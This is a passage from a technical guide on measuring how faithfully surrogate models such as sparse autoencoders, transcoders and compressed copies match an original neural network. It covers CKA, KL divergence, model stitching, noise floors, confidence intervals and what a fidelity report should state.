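A planned list will also miss some weak spots. One way to search for more is to start from the inputs where the two models disagree. Hooker and colleagues ranked photographs by how differently groups of compressed and uncompressed networks labeled them, which required no information about the people shown. Types of people who were rare in the training data appeared unusually often among the photographs with the most disagreement, so someone reviewing them could notice the pattern.

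The inputs on which the two models disagree can't serve as a slice, since their agreement rate is 0% by definition. The researcher has to describe what these inputs have in common without mentioning disagreement, for example as "men with blond hair", and then measure fidelity on new inputs that fit the description. The new inputs can come from data set aside before the search begins. If the slice's fidelity is low in the searched data but ordinary in the data set aside, the low result was probably due to chance.

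## Comparing internal representations and outputs

If a surrogate has its own activations or reconstructs the original network's, a researcher can compare activations as well as outputs. Researchers often call a layer's activations its representation of the input. Two models can have similar representations but different outputs, or the reverse, so neither comparison can replace the other.

### Activation error, variance explained and CKA

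Let x be the original's activations at one layer for a given input, and x̂ the surrogate's version of them. The activation error is the average of ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the two. It depends on the scale of the activations, so researchers usually report variance explained instead, which is R-squared applied to a whole list of activations:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

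Here x̄ is the average activation.

Both measures compare the activations number by number. That works for a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds the original's own activations, but not for a distilled copy, which may arrange the same information differently or have layers of a different size. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this problem by comparing how each model relates the inputs to one another. Its linear version has three steps:

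1. Run both models on the same n inputs and subtract the average from each activation.
2. For each model, compute the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs. This gives an n-by-n table, K for the original and L for the surrogate.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of the two tables: CKA = (sum of K × L) / √(sum of K² × sum of L²), with each sum running over all the entries.

CKA ranges from 0 to 1 and doesn't change when all of a model's activations are rotated or multiplied by a constant. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) explains that CKA can be interpreted as an average agreement between linear readouts, which are weighted sums of activations that predict some property of the input. These readouts are fitted separately to each model, so they can adapt to rotated activations. The network's later layers have fixed weights, so their output from rotated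 activations could be nonsense even when CKA is 1.

Suppose a layer has two activations, and four inputs produce the values (20, 1), (20, −1), (−20, 1) and (−20, −1). The rest of the network outputs "yes" or "no", and the log-odds of "yes" are 3 times the second activation, regardless of the first. Surrogate A shrinks the first activation by 10%, and surrogate B reverses the sign of the second. For (20, 1), A gives (18, 1) and B gives (20, −1).

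| | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation error | 4 | 4 |
| Variance explained | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| CKA | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| KL divergence of the outputs (nats) | 0 | 2.72 |
| Agreement rate | 100% | 0% |

Surrogate B changes every answer, typically from 95% "yes" to 5% "yes" or the reverse, but none of the three internal measures distinguishes it from surrogate A. These measures give the most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, whether or not the output depends on those directions. The first activation has 400 times the variance of the second, and CKA in effect squares that ratio.

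The problem also occurs in practice. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) cites two benchmark studies in which CKA and similar measures often failed to reflect differences in how networks functioned. These measures can miss changes that badly damage a network's predictions and react strongly to changes that have no effect.

Deshpande trained pairs of autoencoders on GPT-2 with almost the same activation error. One of each pair was also trained to preserve linear readouts, and its error on held-out readouts was about 11% lower. Autoencoders with nearly equal activation error can therefore keep different information. The readout-trained autoencoders' average KL divergence on ordinary text stayed within an allowed margin, but they did worse on a test of predicting which of two people a sentence refers to. Preserving readouts that a researcher can refit therefore did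 not preserve everything the network's later layers use.

### Errors of equal size with unequal effects

In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, Gurnee (2024) found that the direction of an autoencoder's errors matters as well as their size. Gurnee replaced activations in the residual stream of GPT-2 small with an autoencoder's reconstructions, and then with random points at the same distance from the real activations. Depending on the layer, the reconstructions raised the KL divergence of the outputs 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. For autoencoders trained on attention layers, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

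Autoencoders tend to produce activations that are slightly too short, but this didn't explain the gap, because rescaling the real activations to the reconstructions' length hardly affected the output. Errors building up across tokens didn't explain it either, since replacing a single token's activations still gave a ratio above 2 at that token.

Gurnee suggested that random points might be an unfair comparison. Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions but the network uses only 500 of them. About half of a random error's squared length then falls in the unused dimensions, while an autoencoder's error may fall mostly in the used ones.

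*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) tested this with more realistic random errors. For one kind, the direction of the error was the difference between two random activations generated with the same averages and correlations as real ones. For the other, it was the difference between two real activations. Both usually raised KL about as much as the autoencoder's errors did, although the match varied by layer. Most of the gap Gurnee found therefore seems to come from the choice of random errors.

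The autoencoder's errors may still be harmful, and they are partly predictable. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) found in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that a linear model could predict about half of the error vector, and more than 90% of its length, from the original activation. Larger autoencoders mostly had large errors on the same passages as smaller ones. A claim that a surrogate's errors are "no worse than noise" is therefore hard to judge without knowing how the researcher generated the noise.

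### How a few very large activations distort the scores

Some language models produce enormous values in a few dimensions at a few token positions, often including the first. Delisle and Tan showed that these "massive activations" can make variance explained almost meaningless. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, roughly 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction. If w is that direction's share of the variance, then:

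unexplained variance = w × (share unexplained along the direction) + (1 − w) × (share unexplained elsewhere)

The autoencoders rebuilt the dominant direction almost perfectly, so that direction added almost nothing to the unexplained variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it accounted for 99.89% of the variance, and the autoencoder missed 33.0% of the remaining variance. The overall unexplained share was only 0.0011 × 33.0%, or about 0.04%, so the autoencoder could be reported as explaining 99.96% of the variance.

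Delisle and Tan also trained corrected autoencoders. They removed the dominant direction from the activations before training and added it back, unchanged, to the reconstruction. The last two columns of the table give the rise in the network's loss, in nats, from splicing in the reconstructions.

| Model | Variance in one direction | Unexplained overall | Unexplained elsewhere | Splice cost | Splice cost, corrected |
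|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 0.238 | 0.213 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.04% | 11.3% | 0.176 | 0.175 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 0.080 | 0.078 |

The autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B left 180 times as much variance unexplained as the one for Qwen-2.5-7B, but splicing it into its network damaged the output less. Leaving out the dominant direction makes the unexplained share more informative, but it still doesn't predict the damage. Pythia-70M had the smallest unexplained share outside that direction and the second-highest output damage in the table. Output damage is only roughly comparable across networks, but these mismatches are too large to ignore.

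The correction reduced splice cost by 44% for Qwen-2.5-7B and by 11% or less for the other models in the table. On tokens with massive activations, Qwen's standard autoencoder had used about 63 of its 64 active features to rebuild the dominant direction.

Massive activations also distort importance scores, which measure how much the loss rises when a researcher removes one feature. Many different sets of features can rebuild the dominant direction equally well, and each training run produces a different set. Removing one feature from the set can raise the loss a lot, so these features rank as highly important. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in an autoencoder trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. With the correction, most of the top 50 had a match in every model.

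The distortion depends on how researchers prepare the activations. For Qwen Scope, a published set of autoencoders, the share of variance left unexplained outside the dominant direction was typically 99 times the overall unexplained share. After Delisle and Tan excluded the most extreme 0.8% of activations, the two shares were almost equal. Readers can judge a figure for variance explained much more easily if researchers state whether they excluded or rescaled such activations.

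### Model stitching

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. The researcher runs the first layers of one network, passes the result through a small stitching layer, and feeds that into the later layers of the other network:

stitched network(x) = later layers of the original(stitching layer(early layers of the surrogate(x)))

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) describes training the stitching layer on training data and scoring the stitched network on test data. The stitching layer is usually simple, because a powerful one could learn the task by itself. Splicing is the special case with no stitching layer, which is possible when the surrogate already produces activations in the original's format.

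Unlike CKA, stitching depends on what the later layers do with the activations. The two are still related. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025), which credits stitching to Lenc and Vedaldi in 2015, shows that a measure from the same family as CKA can give an upper bound on the error stitching adds.

A successful stitch is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched together image classifiers with very different biases. They also stitched networks trained on other tasks and other kinds of data, and even random noise arranged in clusters, into image classifiers. These stitches probably work because the stitching layer only has to move each cluster to the region that the later layers assign to a particular class, regardless of what information produced the cluster.

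Suppose the original recognizes cows by their shape and the surrogate recognizes them by the grass around them. On ordinary photographs, both put cows in one cluster, so the stitch works, but it fails on a photograph of a cow on a beach. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes the problem to standard stitching ignoring a model's invariances (changes to an input that leave the model's activations the same).

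Two precautions make stitching more useful for measuring fidelity. The first is to compare the stitched network's answers with the original's, since accuracy alone doesn't show whether the two make the same mistakes. The second is to repeat the test with an unrelated network or clustered noise in place of the surrogate. If the replacement scores equally well, the surrogate's score is no evidence that it represents inputs the way the original does.

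### Similar outputs from different representations

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that a small KL divergence between two models' outputs does not guarantee similar representations. Their theorem covers models that give each input x an embedding f(x), give each label or token y an unembedding g(y), and use the dot product of the two as the logit:

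p(y given x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / (sum of exp(f(x) · g(y′)) over all labels y′)

Many classifiers and language models, including GPT-2, have this form. The embedding is the final list of activations before the logits.

If two such models have exactly the same output probabilities on every input, and their embeddings and unembeddings vary in every dimension, then their embeddings are the same up to an invertible linear map, such as a rotation or a stretch. The theorem shows that this can fail when the probabilities are only nearly the same. If there are more labels than dimensions, then for any KL divergence above 0, however small, there are two models whose outputs are at least that close but whose embeddings are far from related by any linear map.

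A simplified version of their construction shows why. Suppose two models sort images into four labels and have two-dimensional embeddings. In each model, the four labels' unembeddings are arrows of length ρ pointing north, east, south and west. Each image's embedding is an arrow of length 1 pointing the same way as its correct label's unembedding. Going clockwise, the labels are cat, dog, truck and car in the first model, and cat, truck, dog and car in the second.

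For an image of a cat, both models give "cat" a logit of ρ, the labels on either side 0 and the opposite label −ρ. The models differ only in that "dog" and "truck" have swapped logits. With equal numbers of all four kinds of image, the results are:

| Length of the unembeddings (ρ) | Probability of the top label | KL divergence (nats) | CKA of the embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77.6% | 0.18 | 0.50 |
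| 5 | 98.7% | 0.033 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 99.99% | 0.0005 | 0.50 |

As ρ grows, both models assign the correct label a probability near 1. The swapped labels share the tiny remainder, so swapping them barely affects the KL divergence. But the embeddings don't change as ρ grows. Dogs are next to cats in the first model and opposite them in the second, and no linear map can turn one arrangement into the other.

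Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one training run, the embeddings of trucks lay between those of automobiles and ships, and in another they lay between those of automobiles and horses. The two networks had almost equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but the KL divergence between them was about 1.1 nats, which is large. The example therefore shows that networks with similar losses can have different representations, not that networks with a small KL divergence can.

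The theorem establishes that such pairs exist, but not how often training produces them. In the researchers' tests on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations. The theorem also covers only the last layer before the logits, not the earlier layers, where most sparse autoencoders and transcoders operate.

### Distances that guarantee similar representations

Nielsen and colleagues also defined a distance that does come with a guarantee, the log-likelihood variance distance. Its main component, for each label y, is:

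standard deviation over inputs of [ln p(y given x) / s − ln q(y given x) / s′]

Here p and q are the two models' probabilities. The scale s is the standard deviation over inputs of the first model's log-odds for y against a fixed reference label, and s′ is the same for the second model. The full distance is the largest of several values: this quantity for each chosen label and the reference label, a matching quantity with labels and inputs exchanged, and small terms for differences in scale. The distance uses logarithms without weighting them by probability, so very unlikely labels still count. When Nielsen and colleagues simulated their construction, KL fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the unembeddings grew longer, but the new distance stayed at about 1.32.

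If the distance between two models is at most ε, the dissimilarity of their representations, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. (Each model's embeddings are first multiplied by differences between its unembeddings, so that equivalent models give the same result.) This bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions but 0.00065 for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small. The two CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart, so the bound doesn't limit how dissimilar their representations could be.

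A simpler option is the logit distance, the root-mean-square distance between the two models' logits after subtracting each model's average logit for the input. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) proves that if this distance is small enough, the models' embeddings are close to a linear map of each other. In the four-label example, the logit distance is √2 × ρ, so it rises from 2.8 to 14.1 while KL falls almost to 0.

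KL can limit the logit distance if neither model ever gives any label a probability below some minimum τ:

squared logit distance ≤ 4 × (ln τ)² / τ × KL divergence

But τ can't be more than 1 divided by the number of labels. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the multiplier is therefore at least 23 million, and a KL divergence of 0.001 nats would guarantee only that the squared logit distance is below about 23,000, which is too loose a limit to be useful in practice.

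The 2026 paper also compared copies distilled by minimizing KL divergence with copies distilled by matching logits. On CIFAR-100, the two kinds of copy were about equally accurate, at 48% and 49%. The mean canonical correlation between the copies' embeddings and the original's, which is 1 when a linear map relates the two perfectly, was 0.52 for KL and about 0.76 for logits. On a set of bird images, linear readouts of attributes such as crest color worked well on the original but could barely recover them from the KL-trained copies. The logit-trained copies kept much more of this information.

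This is good evidence for training a copy to match logits when its representations matter. It is weaker evidence that copies with a low KL have different representations in practice, because the logit-trained copies also had the lower KL on the bird images.

### Predictions, reasons and attention in eleven language models

Chlenski and colleagues tested to what extent models that give the same answers do so for the same reasons. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on 3,270 yes-or-no reading questions. They deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded the change in each model's log-odds, making 27,516 deletions in all. For five open models, they also recorded attention patterns and how each deletion changed the final activations.

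The table gives median squared correlations between pairs of models. The last column shows how well each internal measure in one model predicted the effects of deletions in another.

| Measure | Agreement between models | Prediction of deletion effects |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the answer | 0.72 | – |
| Effect of deleting a sentence | 0.45 | – |
| Average attention to each sentence | 0.90 | 0.002 |
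| Size of the change in activations | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Direction of the change, relative to the answer | 0.20 | 0.26 |

(For the size of the change, the last column covers only how large the effects were, not which answer they favored.)

Of the measures compared, attention patterns were the most similar across models but the least useful for predicting the effects of deletions. Even the smallest Qwen model attended to much the same parts of the prompt as the larger ones, although its answers matched the other models' poorly, so someone who compared only attention would have judged it a good surrogate.

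The size and direction of the change in activations help explain the disagreement. A deletion's effect on the log-odds is the product of three factors: the size of the change, how closely its direction lines up with the direction that separates "yes" from "no", and a constant for each model. The models mostly agreed on how much a deletion changed the activations, but not on which answer it favored.

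Measurement noise explains little of the low agreement on deletions. Repeating the measurements gave a squared correlation of at least 0.91, while shuffling the effects gave 0.18. Deleting single words instead of sentences lowered the agreement between models to 0.17.

Much of the 0.72 comes from pooling questions whose correct answer is "true" with those whose correct answer is "false", so the gap between 0.72 and 0.45 is less clear evidence that models agree on answers but not on reasons. As described earlier, separating the two kinds of question lowered the figure for Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o from 0.66 to 0.42 for one kind and 0.35 for the other. Across all pairs of models, the median fell to 0.50 when the answer was "true" and 0.41 when it was "false", while agreement on deletions was 0.43 for both. Pooling inflates agreement on deletions much less because that measure uses the change in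 log-odds after a deletion, which removes any constant difference between the two kinds of question.

The order reversed on questions that both models answered correctly. When the answer was "true", the median correlation was 0.21 for the log-odds and 0.56 for the effects of deletions. Selecting these questions narrows the range of log-odds, which can lower their correlation, and Chlenski and colleagues treat the comparison as a diagnostic. The results don't show that models always agree more on answers than on reasons, but the pooled log-odds showed higher agreement in 360 of 385 comparisons across all of their tests.

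An open model can still help explain a closed one on some questions. Qwen 2.5-14B was the best open surrogate for GPT-4o. On the one third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported the answer, Qwen identified the passage sentence that most affected GPT-4o's answer 82% of the time, compared with 29% for guessing and 63% for choosing the sentence by word overlap. On the other two thirds, Qwen was right 47% of the time. Selecting the questions where the surrogate was most confident in its answer did not raise the success rate for any of the twelve model pairs tested.

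## Setting a standard and writing a fidelity report

A researcher can set a pass mark for a surrogate only after deciding what claim the surrogate has to support. A 97% agreement rate may be enough for one claim and far too low for another. The pass mark also has to allow for noise, since even two runs of the same network can disagree.

### Matching the measure to the claim

| Claim about the surrogate | Main measure | What to check alongside it |
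|---|---|---|
| It makes the same decisions | Agreement rate on the task's own inputs | Cohen's kappa, and agreement where the original is wrong |
| It is equally confident | Total variation or KL divergence at each input | Upper quantiles as well as the mean |
| It writes the same text | Share of identical greedy responses, and first divergent token | Response length |
| It behaves the same on a rare slice | Agreement rate on inputs drawn from that slice | Number of inputs in the slice |

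None of these measures shows whether the surrogate performs the task as well as the original, as Nikolić and colleagues found for close copies.

A surrogate can meet one standard and miss another. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* defines two standards for compressed models. The looser one requires benchmark accuracy to stay within the variation between the original's own sampled runs. The stricter one requires an average total variation of at most 0.01. The paper's compression method could meet the looser standard with as few as 3.3 bits per weight, but needed 5 to 6 bits for the stricter one. Even the stricter standard doesn't guarantee that 99% of top predictions match. In the test described earlier, a model that the paper counts as meeting it had a different top token from the original at 1.9% of positions.

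Fixed limits can mislead if they don't fit the claim. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) examined two limits from Dutta and colleagues: a 2-point fall in accuracy and a 5% flip rate. They compared Llama-3.1 8B with altered versions on 25,282 benchmark questions. A version with 8-bit weights and activations flipped 8.7% of answers with no measurable loss of accuracy. A version that used 8 bits only in attention flipped 9.0% and lost 0.8 points. Both versions pass the 2-point limit and fail the 5% limit. If the claim is about accuracy, only the second version should fail. If the claim is that the copy makes the same decisions, a limit on changed answers is the right kind of test, and the two versions are about equally far from the original.

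Kübler and colleagues showed that the second version's drop in accuracy was real by examining only the roughly 2,280 questions that exactly one of the two models got right. If the models were equally accurate, about half of these would be regressions. About 1,240 were, and chance alone would produce a result that extreme less than twice in 100,000 tries. This form of McNemar's test can show that accuracy fell, but a surrogate may pass it only because there were too few questions, so it can't replace the equivalence test Singh recommends.

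### How much retrained networks disagree

Measuring the noise floor requires equivalent copies of the original network, which can be made by retraining it. Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues (2016) defined churn as the disagreement between two models' predictions, and studied it between successive versions of a model whose training data had changed slightly. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, measured churn between image classifiers trained on the same data with the same settings. The last two columns separate the images one of the networks classified correctly from those it got wrong.

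| Dataset | Accuracy | Churn, all images | Churn, correct | Churn, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 5.7% | 2.6% | 53.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 26.8% | 11.4% | 68.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 15.2% | 5.9% | 44.8% |

When one of the CIFAR-100 networks made a mistake, a retrained copy gave a different label 69% of the time. Someone studying a particular network's mistakes would learn little about them from a retrained copy.

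Most of this churn comes from random starting weights and the random order of the training data. For a smaller network on CIFAR-10, fixing both lowered churn from 8.0% to zero on an ordinary processor. On a graphics processor (GPU), where the arithmetic is not exactly repeatable, churn was still 3.7%.

These floors help in judging the distillation results described earlier. Stanton and colleagues' distilled copy of a ResNet-56 agreed with the original on less than 80% of CIFAR-100 test images. Bhojanapalli and colleagues' retrained networks of the same design agreed on about 73%. The two groups trained their networks differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a copy trained to imitate the original was only slightly closer to it than a network trained without its outputs.

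Retrained language models also differ. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that small models' response rates on individual test prompts correlated at 0.98 between copies from one pretraining run, but at 0.81 between separate runs on the same data. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) measured total variation between models that differed only in their starting weights and data order. It was most often moderate, but a second cluster of cases was close to zero. A single average would describe neither group well, so it helps to compare the surrogate with this floor separately on each slice of the data.

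The floor also depends on the test set. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) found that the amount of churn varied with the examples in the test set. Researchers should therefore measure the surrogate and the floor on the same inputs.

### How much one network disagrees with itself

The same network can also give different predictions on two runs, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions can vary. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In bfloat16, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just large enough for the total to round up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1 after rounding, and adding 0.0027 to that gives 1 again. The order of additions in a language model can depend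 on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and how many requests the server is processing at once.

Kübler and colleagues measured the effect on Llama-3.1 8B by changing only how they ran the model. The last two rows show compressed versions for comparison.

| What changed | Answers flipped | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same command again) | 1.3% | +0.02 |
| One GPU instead of eight | 2.4% | +0.01 |
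| Different type of GPU | 2.7% | +0.14 |
| Different software | 2.8% | +0.08 |
| 8-bit weights | 4.5% | −0.11 |
| 4-bit weights | 12.6% | −1.73 |

A surrogate with a flip rate of 2.5% on these questions would differ from the original no more than the original differs from itself when run on another machine. The 8-bit version is slightly above this floor. Subtracting the floor from its flip rate would not isolate the effect of compression, because rounding and compression can flip the same question. It is better to report both figures.

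The floor is much higher for generated text, since one changed token can alter everything after it. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran six language models in two 16-bit formats on the same hardware. Depending on the model and task, 49% to 100% of greedy responses differed between formats. In one small model, about half of the divergences began at an exact tie between the top two tokens. Repeated runs in a single format were identical. Requiring identical text is therefore reasonable only if the format, hardware and software stay fixed.

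Differences in wording often didn't change the result. Du and colleagues found that for one Qwen model, only 26% of programs were identical in the two formats, but 98% gave the same result when run. On school mathematics problems, however, 19% of the same model's answers switched between right and wrong when the format changed.

Long reasoning makes small tests especially unstable. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. With greedy decoding in bfloat16, its accuracy on a 30-question mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, or just under three questions. With 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation was zero. They recommend either using 32-bit arithmetic for a single greedy run or averaging many sampled runs.

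*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that probabilities change even when the chosen tokens don't. A claim about confidence therefore needs its own noise floor. Yang and colleagues compared a small language model generating text token by token with the same model scoring the whole text in one pass. The KL divergence between the two was 0.0011 nats in bfloat16 and 0.000018 in float16, the other common 16-bit format. The bfloat16 result is nearly as large as the llama.cpp figure of 0.0014 nats for an 8-bit copy of a different model. So a KL of 0.001 could reflect a real difference in one format and only rounding in another.

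A floor can cover several acceptable ways of running a model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether a company is running the model it advertises. The test collects scores from several trusted setups, such as different GPU types, and flags only results outside their combined range. A wider range makes the test less sensitive. For one model, differences between two GPU types made a slight change in temperature harder to detect.

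### Choosing the right floor

A claim about a training recipe (the data, design and settings that produced the network) is a claim about what networks trained that way tend to do. To support one, a surrogate should agree with the original at least as often as a retrained copy does. Because the original is only one example of what the recipe produces, a surrogate that meets this minimum may be a good enough stand-in.

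Rerunning is the right floor for a claim about one network, such as an explanation of why it rejected a loan application. A surrogate could beat the retraining floor by agreeing with the original on 75% of CIFAR-100 images, but it would still give the wrong account of the original's decisions on the other 25%.

The retraining floor is also too easy a standard for most compressed copies. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) uses the difference between two retrained copies as the least difference to expect between two versions of a model. That is reasonable for versions trained separately, but a compressed copy is made from the original's weights and can stay much closer to it.

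Comparing two surrogates requires a third kind of floor, because rebuilding the same surrogate also changes its score. *QDA* (2026), which uses AI agents to design compressed models, rebuilds a compressed model with different random samples of the text used for compression. The KL divergence from the original varied by 0.5% to 1.6%, and the system treats two compressed models as tied if their scores differ by less than this variation.

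A floor shows the best score that is realistically possible, but how much error is acceptable depends on the consequences of a mistake. If two runs of the original network agree on 98.8% of a slice, a pass mark of 99% would fail even the original. Any lower pass mark has to be justified by how the surrogate will be used.

### How many inputs are enough

For an agreement rate *a* measured on *n* independent inputs, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

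margin = 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n)

An agreement rate of 94% on 2,000 inputs has a margin of about 1 percentage point. A rate of 80% on a slice of 50 inputs has a margin of about 11 points, so the true rate could be 70% or 90%. The formula for these margins works badly for small samples and for rates near 100%. If the models agree on every input tested, it gives a margin of zero, even though they could still disagree on others. With no disagreements in n inputs, the upper limit on the true disagreement rate is about 3/n. For 300 inputs, that limit is 1%, because 0.99^300 is about 5%. For small slices with a few disagreements, the Wilson interval is more reliable. For 47 matches out of 50, it runs from 84% to 98%.

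These calculations assume independent inputs, but tokens from one document share a topic and a style, so disagreements tend to cluster within documents. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)r, where *m* is the number of tokens per document and *r* is the correlation between disagreements in the same document. Suppose the models agree on 96% of 50,000 tokens, taken from 100 documents of 500 tokens. The simple formula gives a margin of error of 0.17 percentage points. If *r* is only 0.02, the variance is about 11 times larger and the margin is 0.57 points.

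There is no need to estimate *r*, because resampling whole documents accounts for it:

1. Draw 100 documents at random from the 100, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate the agreement rate over all their tokens.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The same principle applies to any nested data, such as several questions about one passage or several scans of one patient. Felicio followed it in a study of 802 altered models, calculating intervals over the 54 combinations of original model and text instead of treating all 802 models as independent.

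If two surrogates answer the same questions, their results also have to be compared question by question. Kübler and colleagues estimate that, for typical compressed models, treating the two accuracies as independent makes the uncertainty in their difference about 2.2 times too large, which can hide a real decline. They also suggest leaving out questions that rarely flip, to save computation. Leaving them out is useful for detecting a loss of accuracy, but it raised one model's flip rate from 21% to 31%, so flip rates from filtered and full tests can't be compared.

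### An invented audit with two decisions

Suppose an insurer uses a language model to draft policies. A research team has replaced one of the model's perceptrons with a transcoder and wants to use the resulting surrogate in two ways. The first is to survey its features for ones worth studying, each of which the team will then test in the original model. The second is to explain to a regulator how the original model predicts sums of money.

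The team sets its standards before running the test. For the survey, a misleading feature wastes only an afternoon's work, so good averages are enough. For the regulator, the team can check about one sum in 20 against the original by hand, so it requires 95% agreement on money tokens. It also requires the 99.9th percentile of KL to be at most 1 nat.

The test uses teacher forcing on 400 new policies of 500 tokens each, or 200,000 tokens, of which 2,000 belong to sums of money. The team calculates the intervals by resampling policies, and gets the floor by running the original again on a different type of GPU. All of these figures are invented:

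| Measure | Surrogate | 95% interval | Rerun floor | Survey | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate, all tokens | 97.0% | 96.7–97.3% | 99.6% | Pass (95%) | Pass (95%) |
| Mean KL (nats) | 0.020 | 0.018–0.022 | 0.001 | Pass (0.05) | Pass (0.05) |
| Loss recovered | 98.0% | 97.7–98.3% | – | Pass (95%) | Pass (95%) |
| 99.9th percentile of KL (nats) | 4.2 | 3.6–4.9 | 0.05 | No standard | Fail (1.0) |
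| Agreement rate, money tokens | 81% | 78–84% | 98.8% | No standard | Fail (95%) |

The 98% figure for loss recovered comes from losses of 2.10 nats for the intact model, 2.12 with the transcoder and 3.10 with the perceptron's output set to zero.

The first three rows look strong because money tokens are only 1% of the text. The surrogate changes 380 of the 2,000 money tokens, but this lowers the overall agreement rate by only 0.19 points. If splicing raises the loss on money tokens by 0.5 nats, the average loss over the whole text rises by 0.005 nats and loss recovered falls by half a point.

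The upper quantile is the first sign of a problem. A KL of 4.2 nats means that where the original gave a token a probability of nearly 100%, the surrogate gives it about 1.5%. The team looks at the 200 tokens above the 99.9th percentile and finds that 130 are part of sums of money.

The survey can go ahead, as long as the team doesn't use it to draw conclusions about money. The surrogate isn't fit for the regulator's explanation. Noise can't account for the failure, because the whole interval for money tokens lies below 95% and the original agrees with itself on 98.8% of them. The team could train the transcoder on more sums of money, but would then need to test the new version on policies the team hasn't examined yet.

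An interval can also include the pass mark. If the team had tested only 50 independent money tokens and found 47 matches, the interval of 84% to 98% would include 95%. The surrogate would have neither passed nor failed, and the team would need more data.

### What a fidelity report must state

- The claim that the surrogate has to support, and the pass marks, with the reason for each and whether the researcher chose them before seeing the results.
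- The exact versions of the original and the surrogate, the surrogate's size or number of active features, and which components it replaces. If it replaces several, whether errors carry forward and whether the researcher added error terms.
- The source and number of test inputs, any filtering, and any overlap with the data used to build the surrogate.
- For language models, who wrote the text, how long it is, and whether the test used teacher forcing or free generation.
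- The formula for each measure. For KL divergence, this includes the direction, the unit, the temperature and the treatment of tokens outside the top few.
- The numerical format, software, hardware and batch size, and how the researcher handled ties.
- Upper quantiles as well as averages, and the agreement rate on inputs that the original gets wrong.
- The score of a trivial surrogate. For loss recovered, the intact, spliced and zeroed losses.
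- The definition, size and result of every slice tested, including the worst.
- An interval for each figure, and the unit treated as independent, such as the document or the patient.
- The noise floor on the same inputs and measures, and whether it comes from retraining or rerunning.
- How many surrogates the researcher built and tested before choosing this one, and how much the score changes when the same surrogate is built again.
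- The decision for each intended use, and the uses that the test doesn't support.
- Where readers can find both models' outputs for each input, so that they can calculate other measures themselves.
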